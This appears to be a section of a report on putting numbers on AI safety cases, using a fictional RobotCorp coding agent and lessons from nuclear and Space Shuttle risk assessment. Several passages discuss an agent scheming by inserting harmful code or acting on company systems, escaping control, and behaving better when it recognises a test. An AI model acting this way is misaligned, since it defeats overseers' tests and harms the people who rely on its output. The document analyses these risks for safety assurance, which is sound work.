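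The paper combines them in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven probabilities. If they are all equal to p and the developer wants 95% confidence overall, then

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.27%

The other method adds up the doubts. The developer can accept a total of 5%, or about 0.71% for each of the seven parts if split equally. Each part therefore needs confidence of about 99.29%.

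Both calculations assume that the claim is true only if every part is true. The product method also assumes that the parts are independent. Barrett and colleagues say both methods assume independence, but adding the doubts doesn't require it, because the chance that at least one of seven claims is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, however the claims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, correctly describe adding the doubts as the most cautious option. They developed Assurance 2.0, the method of writing safety cases that Barrett and colleagues used.

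With invented but less demanding inputs, including 60%, 90% and 80% for what the three pieces of evidence show, the product method gave about 20% confidence and the sum-of-doubts method gave zero. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for claims about how people and attackers will behave. A full safety case has many more parts, and with 100 of them, each would need about 99.95%.

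A 95% standard is also not high for a catastrophe. If the regulator wanted the total doubt about these seven parts to be below 1 in 20,000, each part could contribute only 1 in 140,000 on average. It is hard to imagine evidence that would make anyone that sure staff will follow a procedure.

### A limit divided among branches

In their 2026 safety case, Barrett and colleagues instead start with a limit for the whole system and then divide it. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. Harm at this threshold is far less severe than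 the catastrophes in frontier AI policy.

| Source of harm | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| – of which scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| – of which mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |

The branches' limits can be added together even if the branches aren't independent, but each way of causing harm has to belong to exactly one branch. An accident with several causes goes to the branch of its main cause. The team hadn't yet tested that rule on mixed cases.

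These numbers are targets, and nobody has estimated that RobotCorp would meet them. The team listed the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as a defeater. In a trial statement of what a decision-maker would understand about the case, the team rated understanding of that derivation as "Not at all" and marked the decision as depending on it. The team set the lower limits by halving the top one, with no evidence that malice and its absence, or scheming and mistakes, should get equal shares. It hadn't gathered evidence for the new safeguards either, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the work.

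A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' software or by acting on RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances. The case allots the scheming branch's full limit of 1 in 40,000 to the software route and gives no number for the other route. Any risk from that other route could therefore push the branch over its limit, even if the software route stayed within it.

A target is still useful because engineers can use it to work out how good each safeguard has to be. Suppose the agent is certain to attempt one harmful change to the code, and the physical limits on the robots would fail to prevent the harm 1 time in 100. Code review can then miss at most 1 such change in 400, since 1/100 × 1/400 is 1/40,000. RobotCorp could test that by planting harmful changes and counting how many the reviewers miss.

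That multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. If the changes that get past reviewers are exactly the ones the physical limits can't stop, the combined risk could be as high as 1 in 400, which is 100 times the limit. Barrett and colleagues list a similar assumption, that the parts of the review process have no shared way of failing, as an open defeater of high severity.

### Sixty thousand trials without a failure

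A developer might try to avoid these assumptions by testing the whole system. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/20,000 and n = 60,000, that is about 5%, so a developer needs about 60,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 20,000. This is an instance of the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures.

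By this rule, RobotCorp would need about 1,200 planted changes with no misses to show that review misses fewer than 1 in 400, which is feasible. Showing 1 in 40,000 for the scheming branch as a whole would take 120,000 trials. Because the claim covers three months of use, each trial would last three months, for a total of 30,000 years of operation without an accident. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to show 1 in 20,000 from 60,000 to about 95,000.

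In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explored this problem for aircraft software, where the target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that if an assessor starts with almost no information and a program runs without failure for some time, the chance that it will also survive a further period is

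time already run ÷ (time already run + further time)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that neither testing nor the other evidence available could justify a claim of such high reliability for complex software.

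An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer trials. Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and others later developed conservative Bayesian methods, which ask the assessor for only a small part of a prior and assume the worst about the rest. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a program contains no fault that could cause a certain kind of failure. The method then assumes that if there is a fault, it causes failures at whatever rate would make the remaining risk highest. That rate is low enough for the fault to have a fair chance of escaping the tests, but high enough to matter afterwards. These are the numbers of trials without failure that would bring the chance of failure in the next trial down to 1 in 20,000:

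| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | About 75 |
| 90% | About 800 |
| 50% | About 5,600 |

Someone who started by considering every failure rate equally likely would need about 20,000. (The rule of three gives a higher number because it asks for 95% confidence in a limit, whereas these figures concern the average risk in the next trial.)

The reduction in testing comes entirely from the assessor's prior belief. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that combining such beliefs with a record of no failures can give credible worst-case estimates. The belief is plausible for a short valve-closing program that an engineer can read in full. It is much harder to justify 90% confidence that a frontier model contains nothing that could lead to a catastrophe, because nobody can inspect the model that way. The trials must also resemble real use, and a model that behaves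 differently when it recognises a test would violate that condition.

### When the argument is wrong

Since testing can't establish such small probabilities, developers have to argue for them, and an argument can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2010, gives this formula for the total:

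total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a developer argues that the risk is 1 in a million. A regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer improved its calculation and got 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000.

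The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1%. Ord and colleagues, using a statistical estimate from the medical literature, suggest that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake can be in the theory, the model built from it or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete. He greatly underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Calculation errors are also common. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results.

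Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. An analysis of a collider at Brookhaven put one such risk below 1 in 500 million per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the stated risk. The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years. They corrected the argument and found a risk below 1 in a trillion.

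The argument was flawed but its conclusion was still correct, so the formula needs both the chance of a flaw and the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that this risk is the hardest term to estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose report includes the same formula, define it as the risk one would estimate without the argument. For a regulator, that is its own prior estimate of the model's risk, made before reading the safety case.

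The formula connects the seven parts at 99.3% with the limit of 1 in 20,000. A regulator with 95% confidence in an argument can't get the total below 1 in 20,000 unless its estimate without the argument is below 1 in 1,000. With 99% confidence, that estimate could be as high as 1 in 200. A developer with a dangerous model would therefore gain more by making its argument more reliable than by arguing for a smaller number.

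*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. Such a number means little, because nobody could be sure enough of the argument behind it.

If the stated risk is 30%, a flaw could just as easily make the true risk lower than the estimate as higher, but a stated risk of 1 in a million can be too high by at most 1 in a million and too low by far more. Critics worry that applying the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. A developer can't use that reply to dismiss the risk from a frontier model, because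 people have described many plausible ways for one to cause serious harm.

### Twelve methods and nine counterexamples

A regulator who wants to use the formula needs a probability that the argument is sound, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). Five used Bayesian networks, six used methods related to Dempster–Shafer theory, and one used weighted averages. They repeated the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. Nine of the methods gave implausible results. The other three had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce or suitably adapt.

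In one test, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence on one of them strongly suggested that the developer hadn't dealt with it. The method still rated the argument acceptable. Its score for support of the main safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence on the other hazards outweighed the bad evidence on that one. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the score fell to 0.08. A developer could exploit this by splitting its well-controlled hazards into as many separate hazards as possible.

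Another method calculated overall confidence in safety from confidence that the developer had dealt with each known hazard and confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Cutting confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced overall confidence only from 90% to 86%. A third method rated the hazard list using a questionnaire about the people who compiled it. A list compiled by one hopelessly incompetent engineer and checked by another could get a very high rating, because the questions were about whether information on their competence existed, not what it showed.

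The inventors had little evidence that their methods worked. Their best evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students, in which one method's answers differed from the students' by up to about one step on a five-point scale. The students differed from their own earlier answers by almost as much. Agreement between the method and the students doesn't show that either was right.

Graydon and Holloway don't blame probability theory itself, and they accept that a method with odd results in extreme cases might still do well in ordinary ones. Testing this would take controlled experiments or a comparison with accident records. They conclude that until someone does so, nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service. That is a reasonable standard for a regulator too, since a developer could choose whichever method gave the most favorable result.

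### Arguments that don't need every part

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism. They no longer recommend multiplying probabilities or adding doubts for general use, because both give very low confidence for almost any large argument, whatever its structure. In their new method, the calculation depends on how the claims support the conclusion. They illustrate this with three claims that have confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%:

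| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All needed, relation unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | Average | 85% |
| All remove the same doubts | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

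The last row is the most promising for very small probabilities, because the chances that independent arguments are flawed are multiplied instead of added. Ord and colleagues also recommend this approach, and their example is a later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could produce dangerous black holes. The study argued that such black holes would decay almost at once, and that if they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge. If they could lose it, any that were able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million.

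The weak point is again the assumption of independence. Bloomfield and Rushby combine 95% confidence from testing with 90% from an automated analysis of a program's code. Multiplying the 5% and 10% doubts leaves 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply this by 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse enough, which lowers the result to about 89.5%, less than testing alone provides. That penalty is too harsh if the only worry is that the two methods might share blind spots, because testing would still provide 95% confidence if they did. Including that case gives at least 99%. But when the same few tests support every line of argument, as often happens with frontier AI, the second line may add no confidence.

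The new method also doesn't help with the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked that example and found that multiplication is exactly right, because each step depends on the one before. With confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in the three steps, confidence in the claim is still about 22%. A developer could raise it only by finding better evidence or adding another way to stop the model.

They reply to Graydon and Holloway that nobody should calculate anything until reviewers have found the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters. By then, reviewers would have rejected an argument with an obviously uncontrolled hazard or a hopelessly inadequate hazard list. The new method also multiplies by confidence in the completeness of the list, so a bad list lowers the result.

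This works better for the extreme examples than for moderate ones. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that it has controlled each of 19 hazards and 80% confident that it has controlled one more, and reviewers accept these figures. The equally weighted average is 98%, which may be a fair estimate of the chance that the system copes with the next hazard that comes up. But if the claim is that the developer has controlled *all* the hazards, confidence can't be higher than 80%. A regulator would have to check which of these two things the top-level claim means before accepting an average.

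### Finding weak points, and putting probabilities inside the case

Bloomfield and Rushby see numbers as a supplement to this logical review, useful mainly for comparing arguments, spotting weak steps and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering. Inputs that nobody would trust for a final decision can still serve these purposes.

In one example, a program has passed its tests, and the assessor builds a Bayesian network that includes the quality of the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. With made-up inputs, the probability that the program is correct after passing is 99.5%. But an incorrect program would pass 33% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3, and most of the 99.5% came from the prior. The assessor traces the problem to the oracle and requires a specification that is easier to test. An incorrect program now passes 13% of the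 time, and the likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5. The final probability rises only to 99.85%, so a regulator who looked only at that number would hardly notice the improvement.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the inputs as "plucked from the air". An assessor can therefore try other reasonable values. If the oracle remains the weakest part under all of them, that conclusion doesn't depend on any particular guess.

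Some safety cases put a probability in the claim itself. Bloomfield and Rushby mention nuclear systems, where the claim may state how often a system fails when the plant needs it. The developer has to support that number inside the case, with evidence and an accepted theory that connects the two. This makes the number easier to challenge. If RobotCorp claims that its reviewers miss fewer than 1 harmful change in 400, a critic can ask whether it ran 1,200 trials and whether the planted changes resembled what a capable agent would write. Steps that nobody can test, such as stopping a model that has already escaped, would still depend on judgement.

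## What happened when nuclear and space agencies relied on estimated risk

Long before AI developers did, nuclear regulators had to judge steps that nobody could test. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that an accident at a nuclear plant could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage, though no such accident had happened. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

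### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Commission decided to calculate the risk instead. It hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a study that took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its document number, WASH-1400. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, had taken over the regulation of reactors that January.)

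US commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. By the rule of three, that record showed with 95% confidence only that each reactor's yearly chance of a core melt was below about 1 in 67. To estimate the chance more precisely, Rasmussen's team drew event trees for failures such as a burst cooling pipe, and a fault tree for each safety system that would then have to work. They had failure records for many of the pumps and valves in these trees and used engineers' judgement for the rest.

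Here is a much simplified version with invented numbers. A pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency cooling then fails if both of its pumps fail (a 1 in 10,000 chance) or if someone has left a valve shut (a 1 in 1,000 chance). The chance that cooling fails is therefore about 1.1 in 1,000, and this path leads to a melted core about once in 900,000 reactor-years. The tree also shows that the valve accounts for ten times as much of the risk as the pumps.

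The team added up the paths that mattered and estimated the chance of a melted core at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the same number as the AI developer's in the running example. Most melted cores would kill nobody outside the plant. Across 100 reactors, the team put the yearly chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people at one in a million, and pointed out that a meteor was about as likely to kill that many people in a US city. The summary gave the uncertainty in these probabilities as a factor of 5 in either direction.

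### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study, and the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound and recommended wider use. They couldn't tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the factor of 5 was too small. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed about that.

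Their worst example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. The team calculated one figure on the assumption that rods fail independently and another on the assumption that 1 in 100 single failures affects all three, then took the geometric mean:

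| Method | Chance that all three rods fail |
| --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 100 single failures affects all three | 1 in a million |
| Geometric mean of the two (used in the study) | 1 in a billion |
| Ordinary average of the two | About 1 in 2 million |

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the "degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". The team had no evidence for preferring one kind of average over another, and the choice changed the answer 500-fold.

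The panel thought that real events, even a single one, could support a better estimate for the shutdown system as a whole. During a test, the operators of a US-designed reactor in Germany had found that its shutdown system didn't work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. If operators test the system every month, a fault lasts two weeks on average before they find it, so the chance that the system is broken when needed is about

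1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 6 in 100,000

which is four to five times higher than Rasmussen's team had estimated.

Lewis and colleagues called subjective probabilities "necessary and appropriate", as long as the analysts labelled them and stated the limits of their validity. They noted that experts had given subjective probabilities only for individual steps towards a melted core, not for the whole event. The experts mostly had experience with steps of that kind, much as people who follow horse racing can set accurate odds because they have watched many races. The panel wanted extra caution about steps nobody had experience with, such as the rupture of the steel vessel around the core. Where data were lacking, it preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number, and thought nobody should feel pressure to be more precise.

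The nuclear industry's research institute thought Rasmussen's study had probably overstated the risk from reactors, but agreed that it had claimed too much precision. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* put the most likely overstatement at a factor of 12 and found the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

### Ten weeks in 1979

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The Commission no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable, according to a policy statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any decision, but they could use them to compare designs. The Commission supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough, and told staff to find out which earlier licensing decisions had relied on the numbers.

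Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation got out.

Rasmussen's team identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this. Rasmussen's study was therefore more useful for ranking dangers than for measuring them, but the NRC publicized its risk estimates more and was slow to act on the ranking.

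### Limits in Guide 1.174

In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as methods and data allowed, alongside its older engineering rules. The policy's best-known application is Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers operators who want to change the terms of a plant's licence, for instance to test a pump less often. The current edition, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets five conditions. The change must comply with existing rules unless the operator is requesting an exemption. It must preserve defence in depth, meaning enough layers of protection that safety never depends on just one. It must leave sufficient safety margins, and any increase in risk must be small. Finally, the operator must monitor the effects afterwards.

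Only the condition about small increases has numerical limits. They cover damage to the core and "large early release", an escape of radioactive material big enough and soon enough to kill people nearby before they can leave. All the figures are per reactor-year:

| | Core damage | Large early release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NRC will normally consider the change without a figure for total risk | Increase below 1 in 1,000,000 | Increase below 1 in 10,000,000 |
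| NRC will consider it only if total risk is low enough | Increase up to 1 in 100,000 | Increase up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Total risk that counts as low enough | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |

The NRC wouldn't normally consider a larger increase. Suppose a change would raise a plant's risk of core damage from 30 to 35 in a million. The increase of 5 in a million is in the middle band and the total is below 1 in 10,000, so the NRC would then examine the other conditions. The NRC calls the lines between the bands "intentionally blurry" and reviews a proposal more closely the nearer it is to a line.

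These limits can't protect against errors in the risk model. If the plant's calculation understates every risk tenfold, a calculated increase of 5 in a million is really 50 in a million, far above the highest limit. Margins and layers of protection guard against such errors because they don't depend on the calculated total. The NRC says it allows only small increases partly because of uncertainty, and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

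The NRC has recently given calculated risk a larger role. Its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) created an optional licensing route that took effect in April 2026. Risk assessment is central to this route, whereas in the older routes it mostly complements other analysis, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*. In July the agency also proposed letting plants use calculated changes in risk to show that a modification needs no prior approval. Under this proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC would have to have found the plant's risk model acceptable in an earlier application, and the modification would have to preserve margins and defence in depth.

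### Panels for questions without data

Some questions about reactors have no failure records to draw on, such as whether the sudden pressure would burst the containment building if a molten core broke through its steel vessel. The NRC needed answers for NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that updated and extended Rasmussen's, according to the foreword to the NRC peer review of its 1989 second draft. Reviewers of the 1987 first draft objected to its informal use of expert opinion, so the team set up formal panels.

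The experts received a written definition of each question and training in how to express uncertainty as a probability. They had time to do their own calculations and presented these to one another. Each expert then gave a probability distribution in a separate interview. The team averaged the distributions with equal weights, unlike in Cooke's method. It also wrote down each expert's reasoning and asked the expert to check the account.

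Even a formal panel's answer can depend on how its organisers run it. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the nuclear industry's research institute each asked experts about earthquakes in the eastern United States. For the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, NUREG-1150 found that the average risk of core damage from earthquakes was about 25 times higher with Livermore's results than with the industry's. The sponsors set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. In 1997 the committee concluded that the differences came mostly from procedure. For example, Livermore had combined its experts' answers in a way that gave one person's extreme views a large influence on the average.

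The committee's rules, which the NRC has since expanded, separate jobs that earlier studies had mixed. A "proponent" argues for a particular theory, while an "evaluator" has to weigh all the theories impartially, including any he or she has published. Reviewers follow the work from the beginning so they can object while there is still time to change it. The aim is a distribution that covers the whole range of technically defensible views, and the experts don't have to agree. The final report must list the data the evaluators considered and justify the weight they gave each theory, including those they rejected. The rules define four levels of effort, from a small team that reads the literature to large panels that meet in a series of workshops.

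Even a study at the highest level doesn't make very small probabilities trustworthy. In the 1990s, one such study assessed earthquake hazard at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste store. When analysts extended its results to a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million, they got ground accelerations of about 11 times gravity, which many earth scientists considered physically unrealistic. The experts' procedure hadn't ruled out these values, though its documentation made it possible to see where they came from. Researchers then looked for outside evidence, such as precariously balanced boulders that had stood for thousands of years and would have toppled in such shaking.

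### The Space Shuttle

NASA relied much less on formal risk calculations in the Shuttle's early years, and it had reason to distrust them. In the 1960s a contractor had reportedly calculated that Apollo had less than a 5% chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely, but six of the seven missions sent to land there succeeded.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

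NASA's managers had a reference class available. A safety officer at the launch site had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24, and thought special care might bring the rate somewhat below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that a crewed vehicle was different because its builders took more care. On earlier flights, hot gas had burned as much as a third of the way through a rubber seal in a booster rocket, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three, even though the designers had intended no burning at all. *Challenger* broke up because a seal of this kind failed.

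*Challenger* was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. One loss in 25 flights is nearly 800 times more probable if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000, as managers had estimated, so this one accident was enough to discredit their estimate. *Columbia* was lost in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. At the end of the programme, NASA analysts estimated that the risk had been roughly 1 in 10 per flight up to *Challenger* and about 1 in 90 for the last flights. Hindsight could have raised these estimates, because the analysts knew by then which parts had failed. But the estimates fit the record. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, there was about a 27% chance of at most one loss in the first 25 flights.

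A ranking of risks turned out to be useful here too. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated for NASA that about 15% of the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure. They pointed out that insulation could break off during launch and hit the tiles. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank broke a heat-resistant panel on *Columbia*'s wing, and the orbiter disintegrated during reentry.

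### Counting melted cores

Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 had been right for all of them, about one core should have melted. The actual number depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | About 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors, since three melted at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
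| Reactors, including partial melting at early plants | About 12 | About 1 in 1,700 |

If the expected number of accidents is one, the chance of three or more is about 8%, so three could be bad luck. The chance of five or more melted cores would be only about 0.4% if they were independent, but Fukushima's three were not, because the same tsunami cut off power to all of them. Counting them separately therefore exaggerates the evidence against Rasmussen's figure. But a single count for Fukushima would miss a weakness in the method. Lewis and colleagues had criticised the study for its inadequate treatment of events that disable several systems at once.

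Rasmussen's defenders can also object to using Chernobyl as evidence, because its Soviet design was quite unlike the two American reactors his team analysed. Fukushima is harder to dismiss because its damaged reactors were very similar to one of those two.

The United States has had one melted core in about 5,000 reactor-years. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year, so even after half a century the US record can't show whether Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right. It does count against the industry's view, because if the chance had been 12 times lower than Rasmussen thought, there would have been only about a 2% chance of seeing even one melted core.

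Regulators learned more quickly from near misses. In a 1982 study for the NRC, analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed reports of incidents at US reactors from 1969 to 1979 and counted each serious one as a fraction of an accident. For example, if the main cooling system failed and the backups had a 1 in 100 chance of failing too, the incident counted as 0.01 of a melted core. The total implied a risk of between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 200 per reactor-year, at least 30 times Rasmussen's figure. An industry body thought this far too high, and the fractions depend on judgement. But the method drew on 169 incidents in a period with only one melted core, and the NRC still runs a similar programme.

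### How AI differs from reactors

Rasmussen's team could start from the failure rates of pumps and valves. As Wisakanto and colleagues point out, an AI model doesn't divide into parts like these. The systems around a model are more like a reactor's, since a developer can measure how often its monitoring software goes down or how long staff take to cut off access, and put these figures in a fault tree. For the model's own behaviour, it would have to use test results and judgement.

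Rasmussen also had a physical reason to think his list of accidents was nearly complete, because a reactor can release large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. His team could therefore work backwards from that one event. An AI model could contribute to a catastrophe by helping someone make a weapon, breaking into computer systems or corrupting research, and these routes share no single physical event from which an analyst could work backwards to cover them all.

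Reactors change slowly enough for operators to build up a safety record. The same design can run for 40 years or more, and a fault at one plant warns the operators of similar plants. Lewis and colleagues still objected when Rasmussen's team applied results from two reactors to 98 others, some of which lacked a safety feature that made one type of accident ten times less likely. AI developers replace their models within months and often change a model's tools and safeguards while it is in use. By the time a developer has collected enough incidents to estimate a model's failure rate, it may have replaced that model.

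The greatest difference is that an AI model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better during the test. A thousand passed tests would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in use. The calculation from the German reactor works because a shutdown system that is broken during the monthly test would also be broken in an emergency, and one that passes is very probably working. An AI developer would first have to estimate how likely the model is to recognise a test and act differently, which neither the nuclear industry nor NASA ever had to do for a machine.
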